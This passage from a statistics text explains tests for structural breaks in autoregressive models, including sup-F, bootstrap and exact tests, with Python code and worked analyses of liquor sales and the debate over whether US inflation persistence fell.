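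Hansen then simulated series in which the parameters changed by these amounts. When only φ changed, the 10% test for φ rejected constancy in 30% of samples. When the error variance changed too, the rate fell to 11%, about the same as with no change. The test for the variance rejected constancy in 61% of samples. Hansen concluded that the data could not settle whether φ had been stable. The three estimates are also weak evidence on their own, because earlier researchers had chosen the periods after seeing the history of the series.

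### The largest Chow statistic

Gregory Chow's 1960 test fits the model separately before and after a given date and compares the total squared error with that of a single fit. With K coefficients and n rows, the statistic is

F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁ − SSR₂)/K] / [(SSR₁ + SSR₂)/(n − 2K)]

where SSR₀ is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, and SSR₁ and SSR₂ are those from the two separate fits. The Wald statistic, which many articles use instead, is K times F.

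The sup-F test calculates the Wald statistic for a break at every date except those near the ends of the sample, and takes the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed the idea in 1960, but the test had no proper critical values until the early 1990s, when Andrews and others worked out its distribution. Searching across dates raises the critical values considerably. For a date fixed in advance, the 10% critical value is 2.71 for one coefficient and 4.61 for two. For a search that leaves out 15% of the dates at each end, the values are 7.17 and 10.01.

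The sup-F test is the natural test for one lasting break, and the date with the largest statistic estimates when the break happened. In a long stationary sample, the Wald statistic for one coefficient is approximately the square of the scaled gap from the fluctuation test, divided by the gap's variance at that date, r(1−r). The earlier gap of 0.98 at the midpoint thus gives a Wald statistic of 0.98²/0.25 = 3.84. Because r(1−r) is small near the ends of the sample, dividing by it gives sup-F more power than the fluctuation test to detect breaks there.

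Old printed tables of critical values contain an error that can affect tests on autoregressions. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the values for tests of eight coefficients, the number in a quarterly AR(4) with a constant and three seasonal dummies. With 15% trimming, a nominal 5% test using the old values rejects constancy 8.4% of the time when the parameters are constant.

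El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, compared these tests on 100 observations from a regression without lagged values, in which the slope changed halfway through the sample. For the largest break, a t-test at the known date would have given a p-value of 0.001, but the CUSUM test detected it only 25% of the time at the 10% level. A version that adds up the full-sample residuals detected it about 50% of the time. The regressor had a mean of 1, and CUSUM tests are even weaker at detecting a slope change when the mean is 0. The best tests averaged a Chow-type statistic over all dates instead of taking the maximum, and the Nyblom–Hansen test for the slope alone did almost as well. According to the abstract, that test and one of the averaging tests stand out as highly robust to changes in error variance, but heavy-tailed errors affected every test.

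### False rejections in persistent series

Diebold and Chen (1996), in *Testing Structural Stability with Endogenous Breakpoint*, compared large-sample and bootstrap critical values for sup-F and related tests in small samples from an AR(1). Their main experiments used a model without a constant. Only the bootstrap values were consistently accurate. Dufour and Ghysels (1996), in *Recent developments in the econometrics of structural change*, summarise the finding as serious over-rejection of constancy.

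El-Shagi and Giesen instead cite Diebold and Chen as finding too few rejections, but their citation refers to the Lagrange multiplier (LM) version of the test. In a linear regression, the Wald statistic is never smaller than the LM statistic, although both have the same large-sample critical values. The Wald version can therefore reject too often while the LM version rejects too rarely, so an analyst needs to know which version a program reports.

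The distortions were fairly modest in Diebold and Chen's experiments, which used a model without a constant. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, included a constant, as almost any forecaster would. For each value of φ, they simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations with fixed coefficients and applied the sup-Wald test at the 10% level with 15% trimming. In a second set of simulations, the standard deviation of the errors tripled halfway through each series. The table shows how often the test falsely detected a break in the constant, in φ, or in the two together.

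| True φ | Constant | φ | Both | Constant, errors triple | φ, errors triple | Both, errors triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 19% | 30% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 17% | 30% | 44% | 26% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 43% | 20% | 41% | 57% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 36% | 55% | 71% | 40% | 79% |

When the error variance stays the same, the test for the constant gives the most false alarms, because a persistent series can stay well above its average for years and then well below it. The search for a break date will usually find one that separates the two stretches. Fitting each side separately also lowers the estimate of φ, so the series looks like a less persistent one with a break in its mean. When the errors triple in size, the joint test gives the most false alarms.

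Heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors do not solve the problem of false rejections. With φ = 0.9 and a constant error variance, they raised the joint test's false-rejection rate from 30% to 61%. Even when the errors tripled, the robust version rejected 61% of the time and the ordinary version 56%. Robust variance estimates tend to be too small in short samples, and a sup-F search includes splits with only about 15 observations on one side.

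Knowing the break date helps, but not enough. *The Performance of Structural Change Tests* (Bação, 2006) simulated a 5% Wald test at a single given date, with 50 observations on each side. The table compares series with no change to series whose mean shifted by one standard deviation of the errors.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
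| Mean shift | 99% | 86% | 41% | 14% | 22% |

At φ = 0.99, the test rejects equally often whether or not the mean shifts, so a rejection is not evidence of a shift of this size. False rejections become less frequent only slowly as the sample grows. With 500 observations on each side and no change, the test still rejects 12% of the time at φ = 0.99.

The test often misses changes in persistence. When φ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the samples of 50 and 50, it rejected constancy 28% of the time. It did so 52% of the time when φ fell from 0.9 to 0.6, but only 16% when φ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, little more than the 11% with no change. Bação concludes that the test is good at finding mean shifts when persistence is low but poor at finding changes in persistence. This makes the two kinds of change harder to tell apart, since an undetected mean shift raises the estimate of φ.

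A change in error variance can raise or lower the rejection rate even when the coefficients stay the same. For example, if φ = 0.9 and the variance rises to 11 times its old level after 50 observations, the test rejects 30% of the time when 25 observations follow the change, 10% when 50 follow, and almost never when 500 follow.

The Wald statistic uses one variance estimate for both periods, which gives more weight to the longer period. For example, when φ = 0 and the error variance is 1 in the 50 observations before the change and 11 in the 25 after it, the difference between the two sample averages has a true variance of 1/50 + 11/25 = 0.46. The pooled error variance is (50 × 1 + 25 × 11)/75 = 4.33, which implies a variance of only 4.33 × (1/50 + 1/25) = 0.26. The test therefore overstates the precision of the difference. If the noisier period is the longer one, the test understates it.

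### Bootstrap critical values

The remedy for persistence is to find out how large the statistic would be in series like the actual one but with constant coefficients. The residual bootstrap that Diebold and Chen recommend works as follows:

1. Fit the autoregression to the whole sample and keep the coefficients and residuals.
2. Compute the test statistic from the actual series.
3. Generate an artificial series of the same length from the fitted coefficients, drawing each error at random, with replacement, from the residuals.
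4. Compute the statistic from the artificial series, with the same lags and trimming.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics at least as large as the actual one.

The same steps work for the fluctuation, moving-estimates and Nyblom–Hansen tests.

Random draws scatter the large residuals over the whole sample, so the artificial series lose any lasting change in volatility. The wild bootstrap changes step 3 to preserve it. It keeps each residual at its own date and reverses its sign with probability one half, so the artificial series are noisy in the same years as the actual one.

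O'Reilly and Whelan tested both methods and a bias-adjusted wild bootstrap. The least-squares estimate of φ is too low, which makes the artificial series less persistent than they should be, so the bias-adjusted version generates them with a median-unbiased estimate instead. Hansen's earlier fixed-regressor bootstrap rescales the residuals but treats the lagged values as fixed numbers. The table gives false-rejection rates for the joint test at the 10% level.

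| Critical values | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.9, errors triple | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.99, errors triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 30% | 56% | 55% | 79% |
| Fixed-regressor bootstrap | 29% | 31% | 49% | 48% |
| Residual bootstrap | 11% | 34% | 16% | 41% |
| Wild bootstrap | 12% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Bias-adjusted wild bootstrap | 10% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

The wild bootstrap does about as well as the residual bootstrap when the variance is constant and much better when it changes, so it is a good default. The fixed-regressor bootstrap fails because its artificial samples leave out the source of the problem, which is that lagged values respond to the errors.

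The following Python code computes the sup-Wald statistic for an AR(1) and its wild-bootstrap p-value:

```python
import numpy as np

def fit(y):
    X = np.column_stack([np.ones(len(y) - 1), y[:-1]])
    return X, y[1:]

def ssr(X, z):
    e = z - X @ np.linalg.lstsq(X, z, rcond=None)[0]
    return e @ e

def sup_wald(y, trim=0.15):
    X, z = fit(y)
    n = len(z)
    dates = range(int(trim * n), int((1 - trim) * n) + 1)
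    split = min(ssr(X[:k], z[:k]) + ssr(X[k:], z[k:]) for k in dates)
    return (n - 4) * (ssr(X, z) - split) / split

def wild_p_value(y, reps=399, seed=1):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    X, z = fit(y)
    c, phi = np.linalg.lstsq(X, z, rcond=None)[0]
    e = z - c - phi * y[:-1]
    actual, count = sup_wald(y), 0
    for _ in range(reps):
        u = e * rng.choice([-1, 1], size=len(e))
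        s = np.empty(len(y))
        s[0] = y[0]
        for t in range(len(e)):
            s[t + 1] = c + phi * s[t] + u[t]
        count += sup_wald(s) >= actual
    return (1 + count) / (1 + reps)
```

To run the residual bootstrap instead, replace the line that defines `u` with `u = rng.choice(e, size=len(e))`.

The choice of critical values can reverse a conclusion. When O'Reilly and Whelan fitted an AR(4) to euro-area inflation, the large-sample p-value for a break in the constant was 0.013, but the break was not significant under the residual bootstrap or the wild bootstraps. The wild bootstrap can still detect real changes. For US inflation, it gave a p-value of 0.009 for a break in persistence. When the model included the output gap (the deviation of output from its trend), the p-value was 0.018, and estimated persistence fell from 0.95 to 0.77 in 1981.

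A single-break test is less suitable if φ may have changed more than once or moved between a unit root and a stationary value. *Bootstrap Procedures for Detecting Multiple Persistence Shifts in Heteroskedastic Time Series* (2020) extends the wild-bootstrap sup-Wald approach to these cases. It also shows how to separate shifts in persistence from shifts in the trend.

### Exact tests for short series

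A bootstrap is still an approximation, because it relies on estimated coefficients. For models with one lag and normal errors, Dufour and Kiviet (1996), in *Exact tests for structural change in first-order dynamic models*, developed tests whose false-rejection rate cannot exceed the chosen level at any sample size. If φ were known, the analyst could subtract φyₜ₋₁ from yₜ and would be left with an ordinary regression, for which exact tests exist. Since φ is unknown, the procedure tries every plausible value. For a CUSUM test at the 10% level, the steps are:

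1. Construct an exact 95% confidence set for φ, as in the section on confidence bands.
2. For each value φ₀ in the set, regress yₜ − φ₀yₜ₋₁ on the constant and any other predictors, and compute the CUSUM statistic from the recursive residuals.
3. Find the p-value of each statistic by simulating independent normal errors.
4. Reject constancy if even the largest p-value is 5% or less. Accept it if even the smallest is above 15%. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

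A false rejection can happen only if the confidence set misses the true φ or the test rejects at the true φ. Each has a probability of at most 5%, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 10%. The same method works for CUSUM of squares, Chow tests and predictive tests. Predictive tests check whether a model fitted to the early data forecasts the later data adequately.

The drawback of these tests is their large inconclusive zone. Dufour and Kiviet applied five such tests to six artificial series, each with 30 observations before a possible change and 20 after it. Of the 30 results, 10 were rejections, 19 were inconclusive and only one was an acceptance. On the series with no change, all five tests were inconclusive. The CUSUM of squares and predictive tests both detected a doubling of the errors' standard deviation. Four of the five tests detected a fall in φ from 1 to 0.95. The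 fifth, which was designed specifically for changes in φ, did not reject in any series. Because there was only one series for each case, these results illustrate the tests but do not measure their power.

### Which tests to run, and what to do when they disagree

Running four tests at the 5% level can produce at least one false alarm up to 20% of the time. A forecaster should therefore choose one main test before looking at the results and use the others to interpret it. A reasonable order is:

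1. Test the error variance with the Nyblom–Hansen statistic or CUSUM of squares. If it changed, the plot needs robust bands and step 2 needs the wild bootstrap.
2. Run sup-F on the constant and lag coefficients together, with wild-bootstrap critical values. Use the bias-adjusted version if φ̂ is above about 0.9. This is the main test.
3. If it rejects constancy, compute the Nyblom–Hansen statistic for each coefficient and the CUSUM path to see whether the level or the persistence moved.
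4. If the series has one lag and fewer than about 50 observations, add the exact tests.

When sup-F rejects with the large-sample critical values but not with the bootstrap ones, the bootstrap result should take precedence, since high persistence alone can explain the difference. If sup-F rejects with both but the Nyblom–Hansen test does not, the break may be near one end of the sample, because the Nyblom–Hansen test averages over all dates and gives such a break little weight. The estimated break date will show whether this is plausible.

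If the sup-F test rejects constancy but the CUSUM test does not, this suggests that φ changed while the mean did not, or that the mean shifted too little or too late for CUSUM to detect. If CUSUM also rejects, the level of the series has probably moved, and the obvious next check is to add a step to the model. If only the variance test rejects, the point forecasts may be sound even though their intervals are the wrong width.

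The results are hardest to interpret when a plot appears to show a large change but no test rejects constancy. The forecaster can then follow Hansen's example by simulating series with the suspected change and counting how often the main test detects it. If the test rejects constancy in 90% of the simulated series, its failure to reject in the actual series is good evidence against a change of that size, but if it rejects in only 11%, the parameters may still have changed by that much.

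## Two published analyses, followed step by step

Diebold's model of US liquor sales passed every stability check he applied. It is much harder to tell whether US inflation became less persistent, and economists have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same data.

### Liquor sales: data and model

The data are 312 monthly observations of US liquor sales, from January 1968 to December 1993. Diebold takes logarithms because the fluctuations grow with the level of sales, then builds the model in stages. A quadratic trend alone leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.125, or about 12% of sales. Adding an effect for each month of the year reduces this to 0.046. Much of the reduction comes from Christmas, as December sales run about 38% above November's.

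The remaining errors are still predictable, with a correlation of 0.70 between neighbouring months. Diebold therefore lets uₜ, the deviation from the trend and seasonal pattern, follow an AR(3):

uₜ = 0.27uₜ₋₁ + 0.24uₜ₋₂ + 0.40uₜ₋₃ + εₜ

Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.05, and the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.027.

An AR(3) has three roots, which determine how fast the different parts of a shock fade. The largest root here is 0.95, so the slowest part shrinks by only about 5% a month. The other two roots have a modulus of 0.65, so their parts become negligible within a few months. The coefficients imply that about a quarter of a shock to sales remains after a year.

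Including the autoregressive errors also widens the bands. It raises the standard error of the linear trend coefficient from 0.00012 to 0.00098, and that of each monthly effect from 0.012 to 0.084. A recursive plot from the model without these errors would have had bands seven or eight times too narrow, and movements consistent with constant parameters would have looked like breaks.

### Liquor sales: from the first sample to the verdict

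Diebold's general procedure starts with as many observations as the model has coefficients. This model has 17: two for the trend, twelve for the months and three for the lags. In Diebold's plots, the recursive residuals rarely fall outside their two-standard-error bands, all the recursive estimates seem to settle as the sample grows, and the CUSUM never comes near its 5% boundary.

Diebold concludes that there is no evidence that the model is misspecified or unstable. A 12-month forecast for 1994 was very close to actual sales, which supports this conclusion, at least over a short horizon.

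### What the verdict leaves open

The three lag coefficients add up to 0.904, close to the sum of 1 that would mean a unit root. The usual large-sample formula gives this sum a standard error of about 0.036, so the t-statistic for a unit root is (0.904 − 1)/0.036 = −2.7. That is well inside the middle 95% of the Dickey–Fuller distribution for a model with a linear trend, which runs from −3.66 to −0.66, and a quadratic trend moves this range lower. The data are therefore consistent with shocks to liquor sales that never fade.

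This matters little for next month's forecast but a lot for the five-year forecast that Diebold also presents. With the estimated coefficients, the forecast error five years ahead has a standard deviation of about 0.048, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±9%. Scaling the coefficients up slightly to produce a unit root widens the interval to roughly ±20%. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about the trend. The trend peaks near the end of the sample and falls by several percent over the following five years.

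The estimates on the left-hand side of all 17 panels are close to meaningless because they come from so few observations. With three lags, fitting the 17 coefficients exactly takes 20 observations. Two years of data leave only four residual degrees of freedom, and after five years each monthly effect is still estimated from five observations.

Bias from estimating the trend and monthly effects lasts longer. Extending the earlier AR(1) calculation to this model gives an average reduction of about 11.5/n in the sum of the lag coefficients. The reduction is 0.10 at observation 120 and 0.04 at observation 312, so the sum should rise by about 0.06 between those dates even if the true coefficients are constant. Each of the three coefficients has its own panel, where the rise is only about 0.02, too small to notice beside a standard error of 0.08 at observation 120. A plot of the sum would show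 the rise much better, as well as how close the model comes to a unit root.

Similarly, a change in the Christmas peak could easily go unnoticed in the twelve published monthly panels. Their standard errors are almost identical because nearly all the uncertainty is about the overall level of sales, which the twelve effects share. The difference between the December and November effects is estimated far more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.007. If December's premium over November fell from 38% to 32%, the change would be about half a standard error in the December panel but six standard errors in a plot of the difference.

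The seasonal part of the model may be incomplete. The residuals have a correlation of 0.145 at a lag of 12 months, more than twice its standard error, and −0.229 at 36 months. Slowly changing monthly effects are not an obvious explanation, because they would normally make both correlations positive. Still, the pattern is worth investigating with more than the lag coefficients.

With 295 recursive residuals, about 13 should fall outside two-standard-error bands even if the model is stable, and "rarely" could mean that five or twenty fell outside the bands. The recursive estimates are even harder to judge by eye, because late in a long sample they settle whether or not the parameters have changed.

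A fluctuation test on the sum of the lag coefficients would reject constancy at the 5% level if the estimate at observation 156, the midpoint, differed from the final value of 0.90 by more than about 1.36 × 0.036 × 2 = 0.10. An estimate of 0.81 would therefore not lead to rejection, although it implies much faster adjustment than 0.90.

The CUSUM result is evidence only against large changes. Suppose the level of sales had jumped permanently by 10% halfway through the sample. The first few forecast errors would be large, but later ones would average only a tenth of the jump and would shrink as the estimates adapted. On average, the CUSUM would reach at most about 44 by the end of the sample, below the limit of 49.

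Diebold's model looks sound for forecasts of up to a year, which depend mostly on the seasonal pattern and recent sales. The five-year forecast relies far more on persistence being constant, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### Inflation: estimates over successive samples

Economists have used recursive estimates in the inflation debate since at least 1991, when George Alogoskoufis and Ron Smith studied long histories of inflation in the United States and Britain. According to Bação, they argued that inflation persistence rose around the First World War, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and again in 1968, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates was collapsing. Burdekin and Siklos later disputed these dates and linked the changes after Bretton Woods to the oil shocks. Neither argument establishes whether persistence itself changed or a shift in average inflation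 made it appear to.

The best-known case for unchanged persistence is Frederic Pivetta and Ricardo Reis's 2007 study of postwar US inflation. Gamber, Liebner and Smith (2013), in *Inflation Persistence*, describe its main model as an AR(3) whose coefficients drift gradually. Pivetta and Reis estimated the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs about the coefficients, and their prior rules out a unit root. They also estimated persistence over rolling samples. They found that it had been high and roughly unchanged since the mid-1960s.

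Pivetta and Reis's intervals were too wide to rule out constant persistence. Cogley, Primiceri and Sargent (2008), in *Inflation-Gap Persistence in the U.S.*, explain that Pivetta and Reis checked whether a horizontal line could fit inside the intervals at every date. If one could, they judged the evidence of change insignificant.

This rule can miss a change that a direct test would detect. Suppose two separate windows of 60 quarters give AR(1) estimates of 0.90 and 0.65. The normal 95% intervals run from 0.79 to 1.01 and from 0.46 to 0.84, so a horizontal line at 0.80 passes through both. Yet the estimates differ by 0.25, which is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so an analyst who had chosen the two windows in advance would reject constancy at the 5% level. Median-unbiased or bootstrap intervals would be more accurate near a unit root, but the rule would still check whether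 the intervals overlap instead of testing the difference between the estimates.

### Inflation: persistence around a moving average

A second objection is that Pivetta and Reis's persistence estimates may partly reflect changes in the mean of US inflation over the postwar period. By Cogley and colleagues' estimates, trend inflation was low in the early 1960s, peaked around the 1970s oil shocks, fell sharply under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker in the early 1980s, and settled near 2% after the mid-1990s. A model with one fixed mean treats these movements as persistence. Under the mean-shift formula from the section on reading the plot, this can raise the estimate of a true coefficient of 0.3 to 0.86.

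Andrew Levin and Jeremy Piger estimated the persistence of inflation using data from 1984 onward. Inflation looked highly persistent when they held the intercept constant, but estimated persistence fell once they allowed the intercept to break in the early 1990s.

Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent reported weak evidence of declining inflation persistence in 2001 and 2005, and several economists, including Pivetta and Reis, questioned whether the decline was statistically significant. In 2008, Cogley, Sargent and Giorgio Primiceri responded with a model that separates inflation into a trend, which behaves roughly like a random walk, and an "inflation gap", the temporary deviation from that trend. The trend and the persistence of the gap can both drift, and the size of the shocks can also change.

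On this view, inflation as a whole has a unit root because its trend wanders. We would therefore expect the largest root to be near 1 at every date, as Pivetta and Reis found, and their result is little evidence of how quickly the gap closes.

The data run from 1948 to 2004. The study uses the years before 1960 only to form the prior, so they serve as a starting sample. For inflation in the GDP deflator, a broad price index, the median estimate of the gap's AR(1) coefficient is about 0.55 in the early 1960s, 0.7 in 1980 and 0.3 in 2004. Half of a shock to the gap would fade in about six months in 1980 but in less than two months in 2004.

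To test for change, Cogley and colleagues compare pairs of dates. For each draw from the posterior distribution (the range of parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data), they check whether the coefficient was higher in 1980 than in 2004. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the GDP deflator and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index.

| | GDP deflator | PCE index |
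|---|---|---|
| Persistence rose, 1960 to 1980 | 76% | 96% |
| Persistence fell, 1980 to 2004 | 89% | 96% |
| Changed by less than 0.05, 1980 to 2004 | 12% | 6% |
| High and almost unchanged, 1980 to 2004 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

"High" in the last row means that at least half of a shock to the gap remains after a year. Based on the GDP figures, the coefficient may have been unchanged, but it is very unlikely to have been both unchanged and high. For the PCE index, the individual bands for 1960, 1980 and 2004 overlap, so the horizontal-line rule would have missed a change to which the model gives a 96% probability.

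Adding unemployment and a short-term interest rate strengthens the evidence. Cogley and colleagues then measure persistence by predictability, the share of the gap's variation that past shocks explain. In an AR(1) with coefficient ρ, this share is ρ²ʲ at a horizon of j quarters. In the larger model, past shocks explain about half of the variation one quarter ahead in the mid-1960s, more than 90% during the high inflation of the 1970s, and about half again after the early 1980s. The probability that this share declined between 1980 and 2004 is 99% for the GDP deflator and 98% for the PCE index. At a horizon of two years, the probability is just under 90% for both.

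These probabilities depend on the model. They also depend on the choice of dates, and Cogley and colleagues chose 1980 because it was the eve of Volcker's campaign against inflation. Knowing the history when choosing a date makes a change easier to find, though they report similar results for neighbouring dates. Their path is also retrospective. They use revised data and estimate the parameters at every date from the full sample, so a forecaster in 1985 could not have estimated the same path.

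### Inflation: sudden breaks

Gamber and colleagues allow for sudden breaks instead of gradual drift. They argue that a method that uses rolling samples and slowly changing coefficients may smooth over an abrupt change. Using data from 1947 to early 2011, they find several breaks that roughly match changes in monetary policy. For the GDP deflator, the evidence favours three breaks over two by a factor of 10.3, just above their threshold of 10 for strong evidence.

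They measure persistence by the half-life of a shock, which they define as 0.5/(1−φ), so the half-life is half a quarter even when φ is zero. Their half-life of 0.485 quarters for consumer price inflation after 1990 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.03, or no persistence. For the GDP deflator, the half-life of 1.09 quarters corresponds to a coefficient of 0.54.

Short regimes also bias the estimates downward. The initial break search allows regimes as short as 15% of the sample, or about 38 quarters. If the true coefficient were 0.9, an estimate from that many observations would be about 0.10 too low on average. A bias of that size could exaggerate a smaller decline in the coefficient, but it could not explain a fall from 0.9 to zero.

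Studies using other methods also find a fall in persistence. Beechey and Österholm (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation Persistence*, let the autoregressive coefficient vary over time and find a substantial decline under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan. *A Note on the Dynamics of Persistence in US Inflation* finds a switch to low persistence in 1984. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies all analyse the same historical episode, so they do not confirm the result independently.

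### The inflation of 2021–2023

When US consumer price inflation rose above 7% in 2021, the old dispute over whether inflation persistence had fallen for good became urgent. If it had, the surge should fade quickly, but otherwise inflation could stay high for years.

An April 2022 note from the Federal Reserve (2022) examined how much the quiet years from 2000 to 2019 should have changed the beliefs of someone who had studied inflation from 1960 to 1999. It found that those beliefs should have changed little unless that person gave the earlier evidence very little weight. The note therefore forecast that high inflation might continue into 2022 but would moderate significantly by 2023. Consumer prices rose 6.5% in the year to December 2022 and 3.4% in the year to December 2023, in line with that forecast.

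Recursive estimates also respond slowly to changes that occur in quiet years, because volatile periods carry more weight. Suppose inflation varied around a known mean with a standard deviation of 3 points for 160 quarters and 1 point for the next 80. If persistence fell from 0.9 in the first period to 0.3 in the second, the expanding-window estimate would drop by only 0.03 by the end of the sample.

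The surge itself creates the opposite problem, because it moves the estimate even when the true coefficient is constant. Suppose φ stays at 0.3 and the series has a variance of 1. After 80 ordinary quarters, average inflation rises by 4 points for eight quarters. The expanding-window estimate climbs from 0.30 to about 0.63, and the 40-quarter rolling-window estimate climbs to about 0.71. When the surge leaves the rolling window, that estimate will fall back, and a reader could mistake the fall for a second change.

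An autoregression also cannot distinguish one lingering shock from a series of new shocks in the same direction. Energy price shocks and supply disruptions occurred repeatedly during the surge. A Federal Reserve note (2024) therefore controls for both when estimating persistence, so its measure reflects how long inflation would stay high without further shocks. This applies the omitted-variable check from the section on reading the plot to a case where the missing variables are well known.

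BBVA Research's *The inflation persistence of Mexico and the United States* (2025) uses four lags of quarterly inflation and a measure of labour market slack. It estimates that US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had persistence close to 1 in the 1970s. From late 2006 to early 2022, persistence was not significantly different from zero. BBVA Research attributes this to the Federal Reserve's success in anchoring expectations.

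That reading is plausible, but failing to reject zero doesn't show that the coefficient is zero. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.15, for example, would have a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.49. A change from "significant" to "not significant" also doesn't establish that the coefficient changed, since a wider interval alone can cause it. The period ends in early 2022, before inflation peaked, so it provides little evidence about persistence during the rest of the surge.

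### Where the disagreements come from

The main studies differ in how they treat average inflation and in how they decide whether persistence changed.

| Study | Average inflation | Evidence used to judge change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivetta and Reis | Included in the persistence measure | Whether one horizontal line fits inside all the bands | High and roughly unchanged |
| Levin and Piger | One break in the early 1990s | Estimates with and without the break | Lower once the model includes the break |
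| Cogley and colleagues | Drifts continuously | Joint probabilities for pairs of dates | Rose until about 1980, then fell |
| Gamber and colleagues | May change at each break | Comparison of models with different numbers of breaks | Several changes, with low persistence recently |

The data explain relatively little of the dispute. The choice of price index affects the strength of the evidence for a decline after 1980 (89% versus 96%). It also affects the timing. Gamber and colleagues find that persistence peaked in the 1970s for consumer prices but about a decade later for the GDP deflator. But the direction of change is the same in both cases.

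Because of the bands, the same estimates can lead to opposite conclusions, as they would for the PCE index. The joint comparison is the right one here because the question is about the difference between dates.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Pivetta and Reis measure how long inflation stays away from a fixed average, while Cogley and colleagues measure how long it stays away from a moving trend, so both findings can be correct.

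A forecaster still has to choose between these descriptions. Suppose inflation is 5% and its trend is 2%. With a gap coefficient of 0.3, the forecast four quarters ahead is 2.0%. An AR(1) with a fixed mean of 2% and a coefficient of 0.95 gives 4.4%.

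## Deciding how to forecast when the estimates have moved

Even when a test shows that a coefficient has changed, it may be better to keep forecasting with the old estimates. The choice depends on how much less accurate the forecasts have become, and whether new estimates, based on less data, would make them even worse.

### What a wrong parameter costs

An AR(1) series with φ = 0.5 and an error variance of 1 has a variance of 1.33. One-step-ahead forecasts made with the correct parameters have a mean squared error of 1.

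If the forecaster has the right mean but a coefficient that is wrong by 0.1, each forecast is off by 0.1 times the current deviation from the mean. This adds 0.1² × 1.33 = 0.013, or 1.3%, to the mean squared error. If instead the mean rises by 1 and the forecaster doesn't notice, every forecast is too low by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which adds 0.25, or 25%.

Hendry (2000), in *On detectable and non-detectable structural change*, argued that harm and detectability go together. Changes in the dynamics that leave the mean alone are hard to detect and do little damage to forecasts, while shifts in the mean are easier to detect and cause most serious forecast failures. The example shows why. For a break halfway through n observations, the t-statistic for the change averages about

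½ × √(n × proportional rise in one-step mean squared error)

With 200 observations, this is 3.5 for the mean shift and 0.8 for the change in φ. A change that barely affects one-step forecasts is hard to detect because the tests use one-step errors.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, proved a related result for an AR(p) with symmetric errors. If the lag coefficients or the error variance change but the mean does not, one-step forecast errors still average zero across all the positions the series might be in. But if the estimate of φ is too low, forecasts are too low whenever the series is above its mean and too high whenever it is below. These errors cancel over many years, but forecasts made during a boom are still too low.

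Hendry's argument is weaker for persistent series and longer horizons. The table shows how much each mistake raises the mean squared error.

| Mistake | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5, unnoticed mean shift of 1 | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| φ = 0.5, coefficient too low by 0.1 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| φ = 0.9, unnoticed mean shift of 1 | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| φ = 0.9, coefficient too low by 0.1 | 5% | 11% | 7% |

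When φ = 0.9, the wrong coefficient adds more to the forecast error than the mean shift does, both one and five steps ahead. This is partly because a shift of 1 is small for such a volatile series; a shift of 2 would add four times as much. If φ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 halfway through 200 observations, the t-statistic averages only about 1.3, so a test will usually miss the change, even though it raises the five-step error by 11%. The increase is 42% when the series is two standard deviations from its mean, so an undetected change in persistence can matter to a forecaster who needs to know how quickly a slump will end.

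### How much old data to keep

Discarding data from the old regime removes the bias they cause but leaves fewer observations. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, show that estimating k coefficients from T observations adds about k/T of the error variance to the one-step-ahead mean squared error. Estimating φ alone from n recent observations therefore adds about 1/n. Keeping an old coefficient that is wrong by 0.1 adds 1.3%, or 1/75, so switching to the new data reduces the mean squared error only after about 75 observations.

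This calculation treats the old coefficient as known exactly. A full-sample estimate has noise of its own, but it also moves towards the new value as data arrive. With n₁ observations before the break and n₂ after it, and similar volatility in both periods, the two effects combine into a simple condition. Dropping the old data pays when

1/n₁ + 1/n₂ < cost of using the old parameter

For the change in φ, the right-hand side is 0.0133. With 200 old observations, the forecaster needs 120 new ones before dropping the old ones improves the forecasts, and with 100 old observations, 300 new ones. With 75 or fewer old observations, dropping them never improves the forecasts, because the full-sample estimate adapts fast enough. For the mean shift of 1, the right-hand side is 0.25, so five new observations are enough to re-estimate the mean after 100 old ones.

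The condition holds exactly when the true change is larger than one standard error of the difference between separate estimates from the two periods. The forecaster can also combine the two forecasts. If z is the true change divided by that standard error, the best weight on the post-break forecast is z²/(1 + z²), which equals one half at the break-even point.

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated AR(1) forecasts with a known break date and different amounts of pre-break data. The table gives the root mean squared error of the one-step-ahead forecasts. The error standard deviation after the break is 1 except in the last row, where it is 0.5.

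| Change at the break | 20 new observations | 20 new, 10 old | 20 new, 100 old | 100 new | 100 new, 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (φ = 0.9) | 1.078 | 1.051 | 1.010 | 1.012 | 1.006 |
| φ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.070 | 1.066 | 1.216 | 1.013 | 1.045 |
| Mean rises from 1 to 2 (φ = 0.9) | 1.078 | 1.053 | 1.014 | 1.012 | 1.007 |
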